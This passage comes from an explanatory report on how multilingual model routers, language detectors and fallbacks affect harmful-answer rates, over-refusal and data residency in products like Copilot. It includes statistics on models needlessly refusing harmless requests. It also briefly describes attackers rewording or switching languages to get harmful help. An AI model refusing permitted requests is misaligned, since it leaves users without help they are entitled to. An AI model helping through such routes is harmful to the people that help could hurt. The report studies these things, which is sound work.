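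*PolyRoute* includes a small test outside mathematics. Its multilingual model had to decide whether customer messages in twelve languages should go to the billing department, the technical department or neither. It was right 77.3% of the time, but its average confidence was 84.7%. Accuracy ranged from 95% in Portuguese to 56% in Hindi, though most languages had fewer than 30 messages, so only large differences between them are informative.

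Some operators might handle this by sending uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model. That would have missed 17 of the model's 73 errors, because the model made those 17 with at least 90% confidence. A language model wrote all the messages, and real customers may write less predictably.

### Where harmful requests go

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin's router study also appeared at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. In it, two open-source routers sent only 4% and 8% of harmful requests to GPT-4o. The routers' training may explain why.

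The routers learned from about 80,000 comparisons in which people chose between two chatbots' answers, plus 120,000 examples that GPT-4 judged. They learned to predict the probability that the stronger model's answer would win. Someone who makes a harmful request may well prefer a weak model's help to a strong model's refusal. If the comparisons included many such cases, the routers would have learned to send harmful requests to the weak model.

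Kassem and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but they found that 45 of the 48 harmful requests one router sent to the weak model were very similar to examples in its training data.

The routers also seemed to choose by the type of request rather than its difficulty. The router that sent 4% of harmful requests to GPT-4o sent it all of a set of single-operation arithmetic problems, which the weaker models could solve equally well. An operator using this router would pay for the strong model on problems that don't need it, and would rarely get its added protection on harmful requests. Adjusting the router's threshold could also switch a whole category of requests to a different model. In one test, raising the threshold cut the share of mathematics questions going to the strong model from 100% to 0%.

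Of two commercial routers from Amazon's Bedrock service, the one for Meta's models sent 69.3% of harmful requests to the stronger model, Llama 3 70B, while the one for Anthropic's models sent 10% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The lower figure isn't necessarily worse, because the cheaper Claude model may have refused the requests too. The researchers measured harmful answers only for GPT-4o and Mistral-7B.

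An operator who found that Bedrock was routing Swahili prompts poorly would have few ways to correct it. AWS warns that the router can't use an application's own performance data to adjust its decisions. Each response identifies the model that produced it, so the operator could at least see which model Swahili speakers were getting.

Sending every harmful request to the strong model would not have prevented all harmful answers either, since GPT-4o, now an old model, gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests in one jailbreak test. Routers can also be sensitive to wording, so users may be able to manipulate them.

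The open-source routers sent 94% to 100% of the study's translation tasks to GPT-4o. These tasks were the closest the study came to comparing languages. A router of this kind might treat a Swahili message like a translation task and choose the strong model. It might also classify the message as harmful and choose the weak model, or fail to classify it as either harmful or a translation task.

### Getting the language wrong

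Most language detectors compare the letter patterns in a message with patterns typical of each language on a fixed list, then return the best match. If a language isn't on the list, the detector can't identify it.

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on web text that native speakers had labelled in 109 languages and dialects. One detector, Google's CLD3, covered only 55 of the 109. The paper uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses text in a language or labels other text as that language.

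GlotLID, the detector with the widest coverage, averaged 96.5 on a standard set of clean, professionally translated sentences. It averaged 68.6 on the web text, counting only languages it covered. The two tests include different languages, so messier text doesn't explain the whole drop. Some of the apparent errors are also debatable, since two people sometimes gave the same line different labels. More than half of those disagreements were between two kinds of Arabic.

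Using a large language model as the detector doesn't solve the problem. On a combined set of tests, GPT-5 scored 91.8 in 76 widely covered languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5. But in African languages, GPT-5 scored 66.6 and GlotLID scored 90.6.

For routing, the most important mistake may be labelling another language as English. CommonLID used a simple detector, langid.py, to remove stray English lines from its data, but had to exempt Nigerian Pidgin, Shona, Southern Sotho, Irish and Scottish Gaelic because the detector mistook too many lines in these languages for English. A product that used this detector would send some Shona speakers to the model it had chosen for English.

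Short messages make it harder to identify the language because they contain fewer clues. *Language Identification via Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) tested a simple detector on six European languages, all in Latin script. The detector was right for 84.0% of texts shorter than 50 characters, 95.6% of those between 50 and 150, and all of the longer ones. An urgent Swahili message such as *Mbwa wangu amekula sumu ya panya* ("My dog has eaten rat poison") has only 32 characters.

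Some words don't identify a language. *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026) gives the example of "ja", which exists in more than ten languages, and notes that a detector may need the user's profile or earlier messages to interpret it. Names and borrowed words, such as "Download" in a German sentence, cause similar trouble.

Accuracy on Turkish depended heavily on the detector. The simple detector identified every Turkish text correctly, even the shortest. PolyRoute's router sent nine of the 28 Turkish test messages to its English model. At least two of the 28 seem to have been English text that the researchers mislabeled as Turkish, so some of those nine decisions may have been correct.

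Many people also write their language in Latin letters instead of its usual script, especially in text messages and on social media. Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, describe a benchmark for the languages of India. The best earlier systems identified the language correctly nearly 99% of the time for text in the usual scripts, but just over 80% of the time for romanised text. Hindi and Urdu are easy to tell apart in their own scripts but harder in Latin letters, because they share many words and have no standard romanised spelling. The word for "complete", for example, can be written *sampoorn* or *sampuran* in both languages.

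Better training data raised the F1 score on romanised text from 74.7 to 88.2. An earlier system was right for 96.0% of text romanised by a program but only 80.4% of text romanised by people, so an operator who tests a detector on automatically romanised messages could badly underestimate its errors.

Messages that mix languages are harder still. *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* (2024) concluded that none of the detectors it tested was good enough for sentences in more than one language. One of them, OpenLID, usually gave a single label or none. Even people disagree about these sentences, because there is no clear line between borrowing a word and switching languages.

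Related languages and dialects cause many errors too. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a common type of detector had an F1 score of only 53 on a dialect test, which the paper's own method raised to 72. These errors may not matter for routing. Confusing Croatian with Serbian changes nothing if messages in both languages go to the same model with the same filters, but it matters if the operator has a localised version for one of the two countries.

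These error rates don't measure how often a user gets a less safe answer. If a detector mistook 10% of Swahili messages for English, and the English model gave harmful answers to Swahili messages 20 percentage points more often than the Swahili model, the overall rate of harmful answers for Swahili speakers would rise by about two points. If the English model were safer, the same mistake would lower the rate. The errors would also mostly affect people who write short or mixed-language messages, which an average over all Swahili speakers would hide.

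Even when the detector is right, the router may choose the worse model. PolyRoute included 51 messages that mixed English with Arabic in Latin letters. The English model sent 88% of them to the right department, while the multilingual model sent 73%, perhaps because it had learned Arabic mainly from Arabic script. The sample is small, and across all 156 mixed or romanised messages the English model's lead was not statistically significant. But a router that correctly recognised these messages as Arabic, and so sent them to the multilingual model as its rule required, might have made the answers worse.

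## How can the safety of a routed system be measured for each group of users?

To work out how often a group of users gets harmful help, an operator needs to know which models answer the group's harmful requests, and how often each model gives harmful help in the group's language. Multiplying the two for each model and adding up the results gives the group's harmful-answer rate:

$$R_g = \sum_m s_{g,m} \, h_{m,g}$$

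Here, s is the share of group g's harmful requests that the router sends to model m, and h is the rate at which that model gives harmful answers in the group's language.

A hypothetical product uses a safer model, A, and a cheaper one, B. Its traffic is 80% English, 15% Hindi and 5% Yoruba, and harmful requests are split in the same proportions.

| | English | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's harmful-answer rate | 2% | 4% | 10% |
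| Model B's harmful-answer rate | 5% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of harmful requests going to B | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Group's harmful-answer rate | 2.6% | 8% | 28% |

Model A receives 10% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and helps with 10% of those, which adds 1 percentage point to the group's rate. Model B receives the other 90% and helps with 30% of those, which adds 27 points.

The Yoruba rate is 25.4 points above the English one, partly because both models are worse in Yoruba and partly because the router sends most Yoruba requests to B. To separate the two causes, an operator can calculate what the Yoruba rate would be if requests were routed in the same proportions as English ones, 80% to A and 20% to B. The rate would fall by 14 points, to 14%. Routing therefore accounts for 14 points of the gap, and the models' weakness in Yoruba accounts for the other 11.4.

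This split depends on the starting point. If English requests followed the Yoruba proportions instead, the English rate would rise only from 2.6% to 4.7%, which would attribute 2.1 points of the gap to routing and 23.3 to language. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because moving a request from A to B adds 20 points of risk in Yoruba and only 3 in English. The first is more useful to an operator considering a change to Yoruba routing, because it shows how much Yoruba speakers would gain. Even if every Yoruba request went to A, the Yoruba rate would still be 10%, and lowering it further would require a better model.

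### The average and the worst group

Across all users, the product gives harmful help with 4.7% of harmful requests. That figure is right for estimating the total number of harmful answers, but it is a poor guide to the rate for any one group. English speakers send most of the requests, so the average mostly reflects their low rate. Yoruba accounts for 5% of the harmful requests but 30% of the harmful answers.

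The average can improve while the worst-off group becomes less safe. Suppose the operator stops sending English requests to B and sends it all the Yoruba requests instead. The English rate falls to 2% and the Yoruba rate rises to 30%, but the average drops from 4.7% to 4.3%.

An attacker can also switch languages. If the dog poisoner speaks English but has a translation program, they can use the language with the highest rate and get help 28% of the time, assuming the translation preserves the request's meaning. Someone who tries all three languages has at least a 28% chance of getting help in one of them, and about a 35% chance if the three outcomes are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because a model that refuses a request in English is more likely to refuse it in Hindi too.

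The worst-group rate is the highest harmful-answer rate of any group, which is 28% here. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) lists worst-case subgroup performance among the usual measures of unequal performance, along with the ratio between the lowest and highest results. The ratio is harder to interpret on its own because it doesn't show how high the rates are. Two groups with rates of 0.1% and 1% have almost the same ratio as the English and Yoruba speakers here, but both receive harmful answers far less often than the Yoruba speakers.

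Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, use the term "disaggregated evaluation" for testing a system and reporting results separately for different groups. They describe the idea as conceptually simple but warn that design choices can change the results. One such choice here is whether to group people or messages. Many Yoruba speakers also write in English, and someone who used each language half the time would face a rate of about 15%, which the table does not show.

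The number of groups can also become unmanageable. A product with twelve languages, three regions and two subscription plans has 72 groups. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* suggests testing the underlying model to narrow the search. In a routed product, those tests give each model's rates but not the share of each group's requests that goes to each model, so they would miss the 14 points that come from routing. They still save a lot of work, because two models in twelve languages need only 24 tests. The operator can then get the shares for all 72 groups without grading any answers, by running the test requests through the router and recording which model each one reaches.

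The operator has to keep the rates separate by language until it has applied the shares. Averaged over the product's harmful requests, model A's rate is 2.7% and model B's is 7.3%, and B receives 28% of the requests. Combining these figures gives 4.0%, but the true average is 4.7%. This estimate is too low because B gets a larger share of the languages it handles worst.

### Harmful requests may go to different models

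The shares in the formula must be calculated from harmful requests. An operator's ordinary traffic records mostly show where harmless requests go, and a router may route harmful ones differently.

The Bedrock router for Anthropic's models sent the stronger model only 10% of the harmful requests that Kassem and colleagues tried, but 80% of the mathematics questions and 70% of the writing tasks from a standard chatbot test. The router for Meta's models sent 75% of the writing tasks to the stronger model, close to its share of harmful requests. An operator therefore can't assume that a router sends the stronger model the same share of harmful requests as of other requests.

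In the invented product, 90% of harmful Yoruba requests go to model B. If the operator had estimated that share at 30% from writing tasks, as with the Bedrock router for Anthropic's models, the formula would have given a Yoruba rate of 16% instead of 28%.

Fallbacks can cause a similar error. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's figure that more than 95% of sessions have no fallback. If the filter works as intended, though, the fallback model, not Fable 5, answers nearly all dangerous requests about biology or hacking. The fallback model's harmful-answer rate therefore matters most for those subjects.

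The shares can also change quickly. Anthropic said the August update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, was meant to help with everyday questions, such as understanding symptoms or interpreting lab results. The update therefore changed the route for many harmless requests, and it may also have changed the route for some dangerous ones. After an update like this, an operator would have to measure the shares again for both kinds of request.

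The other half of the formula can also mislead, because a model's general rate in a language may not apply to the requests the router sends it. Suppose B gives harmful help with 20% of the Hindi requests it receives, but would do so with only 4% of those that go to A. Tested on all the Hindi requests, B scores 12%, as in the table. But the Hindi group's rate would be 12%, not the 8% the formula gives, because the router sends B the requests it handles badly. A router that chooses by type of request could easily do this.

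The most reliable check is to send harmful test requests through the whole product in each language and grade the responses. This measures each group's rate directly, however the router assigns requests. The formula can then help explain the result if the operator also records which model answered each request.

### Counting needless refusals

The same calculation works for over-refusal, with harmless requests in place of harmful ones. The shares should also come from harmless requests, especially ones on sensitive subjects, like the question from the owner of the poisoned dog. For simplicity, suppose the shares are the same as before, and that A's caution makes it refuse more of these requests than B.

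| | English | Hindi | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's over-refusal rate | 4% | 6% | 20% |
| Model B's over-refusal rate | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Group's over-refusal rate | 3.6% | 4.5% | 6.5% |

The average over-refusal rate is 3.9%, and Yoruba speakers again have the highest rate. Sending Yoruba requests to A and B in the English proportions would lower the harmful-answer rate for Yoruba speakers from 28% to 14% but raise their over-refusal rate from 6.5% to 17%. An operator who tested only harmful requests would miss that increase. If sensitive but harmless requests were ten times as common as harmful ones, the new routing would cause 7.5 needless refusals for each harmful answer it prevented.

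Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, has real figures for this calculation. It reports results for four models in seven languages, on both harmful requests and harmless requests about sensitive topics. The table shows two of these models, neither of them current, with the harmless-response rates converted to harmful-answer rates.

| | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
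| Harmful answers, English | 0.89% | 1.40% |
| Harmful answers, Hindi | 0.22% | 2.08% |
| Over-refusal, English | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Over-refusal, Hindi | 1.06% | 0.13% |

If a router sent 80% of English requests to Opus and 20% to Sonnet, and did the reverse for Hindi, the harmful-answer rate would be 1.0% in English and 1.7% in Hindi. If Hindi requests were split in the same proportions as English ones, the Hindi rate would be only 0.6%. The models' behaviour in Hindi would therefore put the rate 0.4 points below the English rate, but the routing would add 1.1 points, making Hindi speakers less safe than English speakers.

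Over-refusal moves in the opposite direction. Under the hypothetical router, the rate would be about 0.3% in both languages, but sending Hindi requests to each model in the same proportions as English requests would raise the Hindi rate to 0.9%. The router would still give the two groups harmful answers at different rates.

These differences are small, and Anthropic describes the test as nearly saturated, meaning that recent models get almost everything right. Its tables by language also omit error bars. Still, Anthropic reports in the system card that refusals of harmless requests were more common in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, with no matching pattern on harmful requests, so one measure would not have predicted the other.

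A broader comparison, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), also supports measuring both how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones. Across 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was only −0.032, where 0 means no linear relationship. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The paper concludes that a model's refusal rate provides essentially no information about its vulnerability. That conclusion is a little strong, because a sample of 21 models is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41.

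A single refusal rate is a poor measure of safety because it mixes refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless ones. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report the two separately. They add that when a model often refuses plainly harmless questions, the cause may be poor instruction-following as well as excessive safety training. A Yoruba speaker would be refused in either case, but the operator would need a different fix for each cause.

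### Testing the route as well as the model

Instructions and filters can greatly change how often a model gives harmful answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 tests the same model with and without the instructions it receives on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.3% of single harmful requests without the instructions and 0.5% with them, while its over-refusal rate rose from 0% to 0.34%.

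The instructions also changed Fable 5.1's ranking, from the least safe of five models without them to practically tied for the safest of four on claude.ai. An operator who relied on tests without instructions could therefore choose the wrong model for a product with good instructions. The 5.3% probably overstates the danger, since Anthropic graded conservatively and counted some answers that discouraged drug use but included practical detail. Neither figure reflects the filters that Anthropic adds in production.

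This newer system card pools the seven languages into one rate for each model and setting, so readers can't apply the formula to Hindi speakers as they could with the February figures. Neither card covers Yoruba or Swahili.

The September card includes a test of a whole system with its filters and fallbacks. An AI investigator held simulated conversations with Fable 5.1, and another model scored its behaviour. When a filter flagged a request, the system switched models as it would for a real user. The switches caused "minor regressions on several dimensions" because the fallback models behaved somewhat worse than Fable 5.1. Anthropic points out that the fallback models are also less capable of giving dangerous help.

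This is close to the test a language-routed product needs, but Anthropic says the audit gives too little weight to problems that are more common in other languages because most of its conversations were in English. The results are also average scores on a scale up to 10, so they don't show what share of requests got harmful answers. The same design could work for language groups if the investigator wrote in, for example, Yoruba and the judge could reliably grade conversations in that language.

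A filter that misses more harmful answers in one language than in another can shrink the difference between two groups' rates while increasing the ratio. Suppose the invented product used a guard model with HaloGuard 2.0's miss rates, 4.6% in English and 22.2% in Hindi, and that it missed the models' harmful answers at random. The rate of harmful answers reaching users would fall from 2.6% to 0.12% in English and from 8% to 1.8% in Hindi. Both groups would be much safer, and the difference between them would shrink from 5.4 points to 1.7. But the Hindi rate would go from three times the English rate to about fifteen times. Because this would look like progress toward equality or a setback depending on which measure an operator reported, it is better to publish the rates themselves.

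### How many prompts are enough?

A test with no harmful answers doesn't prove that the harmful-answer rate is zero. If the true rate were 3%, the chance of 100 safe answers in a row would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. So a clean result on 100 prompts still allows a true rate of up to about 3%. In general, this upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of prompts. It is roughly 14% with 20 prompts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts.

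The usual formula for error bars fails badly here. It estimates the uncertainty from the observed rate p and the number of prompts n:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When a test finds no failures, p is 0 and the error bar disappears, even though the true failure rate may still be higher. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested this formula on 80,000 simulated sets of results with 3 to 100 questions each. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

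They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which still gives sensible results when the failure rate is near zero. For no failures in 100 prompts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. Even the alarming Yoruba result in the invented case, 28 failures in 100, would leave a lot of uncertainty, with an interval from about 20% to 37%.

A safety test needs enough prompts in each language, however many it has in total. Bowyer and colleagues argue that when a benchmark consists of different sub-tasks, its overall size can't justify the usual formula, and testers should treat each sub-task separately. The same reasoning applies to languages. If a test has 10,000 English prompts and 50 Yoruba ones, its safety estimate for Yoruba speakers is based on only 50 prompts. Ten rewordings of one request also provide less information than ten separate requests, because a model that refuses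 one version will probably refuse the others.

An operator with a limited budget can use each model's share of the requests to decide where to test most. In the invented product, the router sends B 90% of the Yoruba requests, so an error of 5 points in B's Yoruba rate would move the group's rate by 4.5 points, while the same error in A's would move it by half a point. At least while that share holds, B needs far more Yoruba test prompts than A.

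Small tests also tend to exaggerate the worst-group rate. If twelve languages all had a true rate of 5% and each got 100 prompts, the worst result would average nearly 9% by chance. The operator should test the apparent worst group again with new prompts before drawing conclusions about that language. More prompts won't remove errors by the judge or the translator, though.

### What should the router be compared with?

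An operator may also want to know whether the router makes the product safer than a single model would. In the invented product, sending everything to A would lower the average harmful-answer rate from 4.7% to 2.7%, so the only reason to use the router would be that B is cheaper or refuses less. Routing by language can be safer than any single model when different models are safest in different languages, as with Gemma 4 E4B in English and AfriqueQwen3.5 9B in the African languages.

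With real models, the operator must first choose a single model to compare the router with. Bhatti and Vaddina show in *False Floors* that this choice can determine the result. They used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in English, covering seven categories of harm. They drew 200 random pairs of models and built a router for each pair, always holding back some categories for testing. They then compared the router with the better single model of the pair, choosing that model in two different ways.

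| | Harmful answers | Router compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model chosen with the test answers | 18.7% | 3.6 points worse |
| Fixed model chosen on the training data | 23.0% | 0.7 points better |
| Router | 22.3% | |

The router's answers are the same in both comparisons, but it looks clearly worse than the first fixed model and slightly better than the second. No operator could have picked the first model in advance, because that requires knowing which model would do better on the test. The second model was chosen using only what an operator would have known. The router's lead over the second model is small, so these figures are better evidence against the first comparison than in favour of routers.

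The new requests in this experiment differed from the training requests in type but not in language. A similar error seems likely if an operator develops a router with English prompts, tests it in Yoruba, and compares it with whichever fixed model did best in that test. The paper doesn't measure that case, and the error could be larger or smaller. The operator can guard against it by choosing the fixed model before looking at the Yoruba results, or by choosing it with one set of Yoruba prompts and testing it with another.

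The comparison should also include over-refusal. The model with the fewest harmful answers had 1.62 times the median over-refusal rate, so if the median model turned away 5% of worried dog owners, this one would turn away about 8%. A router that gave slightly more harmful answers than that model might still be the better product, but a test that used only harmful requests would always rank it lower.

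## What happens to users' data when a different model answers?

Suppose a vet in Munich pastes a letter from the owner of the poisoned dog into Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, and asks for a summary. The letter gives the owner's name and address and accuses a neighbour. Copilot can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Two of them might write equally good and safe summaries, but the choice of model can determine which company processes the letter, in which country, how long it keeps the letter and whether it may train on it. The practice may also need a record of where the letter went, in case the owner asks.

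Copilot's data terms depend on the customer's region and settings, and language isn't a documented factor. But a product that sent different languages to different models could handle their data under different terms. For example, if an operator's best Swahili model ran only in the United States, Swahili messages would go there while German ones stayed in Europe.

### Claude in Microsoft 365 Copilot

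In January 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft "subprocessor", a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. Before that, Microsoft offered Claude, Anthropic's family of models, under Anthropic's commercial terms. The change put Claude under Microsoft's product terms and data protection agreement, so customers no longer needed a separate agreement with Anthropic.

Data sent to Claude was still processed outside Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, a data residency commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and the four EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). On January 7, Microsoft added Claude to its list of continuing transfers out of the boundary. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), the data went from Microsoft's cloud to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States. OpenAI's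 models ran in Microsoft's own cloud.

Microsoft turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers but left it off in the EU, EFTA and the UK, where an administrator had to opt in. Microsoft didn't offer Claude in its government clouds.

A second setting, for only Word, Excel and PowerPoint, had a different default. Microsoft turned it on for customers in the EU, EFTA and the UK whose accounts were created after March 25, 2026, and told administrators of older accounts to check their default. A copy of a Microsoft notice, itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, gives May 4 as the start date and confirms that the processing took place outside the boundary.

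The two settings were separate, so an administrator could have found the general one off while Claude was still processing the company's spreadsheets outside the boundary. Other announcements may have added to the confusion. On April 30, for example, Microsoft (2026) said users would be able to choose Claude when editing Word documents, and that this option would be off by default in the same regions.

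### The change on December 9

On November 5, Microsoft executive Lamanna announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that Claude would move inside the EU Data Boundary for EU and EFTA customers by the end of 2026. Lamanna also said that the general setting was off by default for those customers. According to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), Microsoft will turn Claude on from December 9 for customers who have made no choice. It will stay off if an administrator has explicitly turned it off.

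Microsoft is also retiring the separate setting for its office apps. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) reports that organizations using it will move to "All users" across Copilot unless an administrator chooses another option first. An administrator who limited Claude to Word, Excel and PowerPoint will therefore have to change the settings again to keep it out of the rest of Copilot.

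*Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026) cites a report in *The Register* that Claude will be on by default for UK customers and that their data will be processed in the United States. The EU Data Boundary doesn't cover the UK.

| Customer who has made no choice | General Claude setting before December 9 | From December 9 | Where Claude will run |
|---|---|---|---|
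| EU and EFTA | Off | On | Inside the boundary, once the move is complete |
| UK | Off | On | United States |
| Most other countries | On | On | Mainly the United States |

A vet in London and a vet in Munich could soon paste the same letter into the same product and get a summary from the same model, but have the letter processed on different continents.

EU customers could also have Claude turned on before their processing moves inside the boundary. Microsoft has promised the move by the end of the year, but the new default starts on December 9, and neither blog mentions a guarantee that the default will wait for the move.

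The country where a request is processed can also change when the model stays the same. Microsoft's flex routing feature lets EU and EFTA customers' requests go to the United States, Canada or Australia when demand is high. It is on by default for eligible accounts created after March 25, 2026. Stored data stays in the boundary, except for a limited amount from which Microsoft has removed direct identifiers. If flex routing applies to Claude after the move, a Munich practice that has left it on could still have a letter processed in Australia at busy times.

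### The administrator chooses for everyone

Lamanna wrote that customers "will no longer need to choose" between Claude and Microsoft's regional commitments, so until the move, an administrator had to make that choice. If a practice kept Claude off, its data stayed local, but its staff lost some features and couldn't use Claude even for tasks it did better. Turning Claude on gave staff those options, but the data in every letter they gave to Claude no longer stayed local.

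An administrator can allow Claude only for certain people or groups, such as the marketing team but not the staff who handle medical records. The vet has less control. In Excel or the research assistant, Researcher, users can pick Claude if the administrator allows it, and Copilot shows when it is using Claude. But they can't choose which country their data goes to. According to *Copilot*, an article on these settings by the Swiss hosting company Cyberdine Systems, people without an administrator role can't see the settings page.

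Picking a model doesn't always mean picking a single company either. Microsoft says Researcher can write a report with one model and then use another to improve it. Copilot Cowork, which carries out tasks across Microsoft's apps, uses Anthropic's models. The dog's owner, who is named in the letter, has no Copilot screen where they could notice or refuse any of this.

Microsoft publishes a list of its subprocessors, and customers can subscribe to updates. The practice can use the list to see which companies might have received the letter. To find out which ones did, it would need a record of the model, company and country for each request, including any second model that checked the answer. Microsoft's pages on Claude and flex routing describe organization-wide settings but no such record, and the settings wouldn't show whether a particular letter left Europe at a busy time.

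### Models that come with different terms

For some of Anthropic's models, including Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's terms apply instead of Microsoft's, and the data may leave the customer's region. Microsoft says that Anthropic controls how this data is stored and processed. Moving the other Claude models into the EU Data Boundary doesn't change this. The models under Anthropic's terms are off by default everywhere.

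Cyberdine Systems summarizes the retention periods in Microsoft's documentation:

| What Anthropic keeps | For up to |
|---|---|
| Requests and answers | 30 days |
| Content that its misuse checks flag | Two years |
| The scores from those checks | Seven years |

Anthropic won't train on this data without express permission. That matters to the dog's owner, but it doesn't limit how long Anthropic may keep the letter. Microsoft seems to have been uneasy about the policy, judging by the title of PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

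According to itelio's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 available in Copilot Cowork (Frontier)*, a message tells users that the model provider keeps their prompts and responses. This message is more useful than a model's name alone, because few users would know that Fable 5 and another Claude model come with different data terms.

An accurate label could still mislead users after a fallback, because it shows only the model that wrote the answer. If the first model requires data retention, its terms would presumably still cover the request, since the user had already submitted it to that model.

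### Apple's terms for Qwen

Apple asks users in mainland China before it sends anything to Qwen, while in Copilot that choice mostly belongs to an administrator. China Daily reports that Alibaba has promised not to use the requests or answers to train its models.

Baptista reported for Reuters that Apple's short-lived August guide for Mac users included a similar restriction, saying that Alibaba couldn't use the material to train or improve its models. The guide also said users had to sign in to a Qwen account. By October the companies were describing a second option, signing in through Apple. The difference could matter for privacy, because using an existing Qwen account presumably makes it easier for Alibaba to connect a request about rat poison to everything else in that account.

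A promise not to train on users' data does not specify how long Alibaba stores a request or who can read it. China Daily's report gives no retention period.

Apple gives more detail about the ChatGPT route that users have elsewhere. Its *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* says that Apple sends ChatGPT the request and any attachments, along with details such as the time zone, country, device type and language, but hides the user's IP address. OpenAI therefore receives the user's language as a separate piece of data, which a router could use without having to detect the language itself. Users can also turn off the confirmation step, after which requests may go to ChatGPT without asking them again.

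Apple's own cloud has stricter terms. Apple says its Private Cloud Compute servers don't keep the data they process or make it accessible to Apple. The Gemini models behind the rebuilt Siri run on those servers or on Google servers reserved for Apple. 9to5Mac's *Apple reveals how Siri AI features work in China* reports that neither Apple nor Google can access the data on either set of servers, and suggests that the use of Qwen in China raises privacy questions. Those questions are reasonable, but so far they rest mostly on a lack of detail about Qwen rather than any known misuse of data.

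### When a model has no European option

A commitment to keep data in one region can determine which model answers. OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3 with global and US data processing zones, but no EU zone and no date for adding one, according to The AI Downside's *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026). A European hospital that had to keep its data in the EU would therefore have needed a different model, with its own safety tests.

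The post's claim that Europe "doesn't get it at all" goes too far, because customers without a data residency requirement don't need a European zone and the lack of one doesn't stop them from using the global zone. The post also comes from a blog devoted to AI's downsides and appeared less than a week after the launch. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since added a European zone.

### What the law requires

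EU law doesn't generally require personal data to stay in the EU, and Lamanna describes the EU Data Boundary as going beyond current regulation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows transfers to other countries under certain conditions, such as when the European Commission has decided that the country protects data adequately, or when the companies have signed Commission-approved standard contract clauses.

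Under Article 13 of the GDPR, an organization that collects personal data from someone must tell them who will receive it and whether it intends to send it outside the area the GDPR covers. For the letter, that duty would normally fall on the vet's practice, with Microsoft and Anthropic processing the data on its behalf. But the practice can name categories of recipients, such as "providers of AI services", instead of specific companies, and it gives this information when it collects the data. Article 13 therefore doesn't require a new notice each time a router picks a different company's model.

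The owner can learn more by asking. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that people who ask for access to their data are generally entitled to the actual names of the recipients. A practice without a record for each request might struggle to answer accurately.

TechRadar says organizations that keep flex routing on may need to formally assess the privacy risks and update what they tell employees and customers. Directions on Microsoft says Anthropic's status as a subprocessor may not satisfy every company subject to the GDPR, though its comment predates the move into the boundary.

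Chinese law affects routing at an earlier stage by helping determine which models a product can offer. Interim measures from 2023 require public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the regulator. Apple became the first foreign company approved to offer its own AI model in China when its on-device service was registered in July, according to MacRumors (2026).

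The same measures forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or illegally keeping requests that identify a user. Registration doesn't show how well a provider follows those rules or how often its model gives harmful answers.

### Privacy and safety can differ

Moving Claude from a server in Virginia to one in Frankfurt changes the privacy of users' data, but it should make little difference to what Claude refuses if the model, instructions and filters stay the same. Replacing Claude with another model in Frankfurt could change both privacy and safety.

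Fable 5 shows that a route can be strong on safety but weaker on privacy. In FAR.AI's tests, its safeguards held against requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but it comes with a requirement that Anthropic keep users' requests. Topedia Blog's *New Microsoft 365 Admin setting to control AI Models in Preview* quotes Anthropic as saying it keeps them for "trust and safety purposes". This is plausible, since someone planning an attack could split the work into requests that each look harmless, and an investigator would need the earlier ones to see the pattern. Anthropic would keep the letter too, even though the dog's owner gains little from that protection.

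An operator can run Mistral-7B, a small open model, on its own computers without sending requests to another company. But the router study by Kassem and colleagues showed that the model readily complies with harmful requests, so the poisoner would get help without another company seeing the request.

Errors in a safety filter can also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years instead of 30 days. Suppose its checks flagged 1% of harmless messages in English and 4% in Hindi. If Anthropic kept everything for as long as its policy allows, it would hold harmless messages for an average of 37 days in English and 58 days in Hindi. These error rates are invented, and Anthropic hasn't published real ones by language. But if its checks are as uneven across languages as some other developers' guard models, it will store some speakers' messages for longer.

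## Who bears the cost, and when is the difference unfair?

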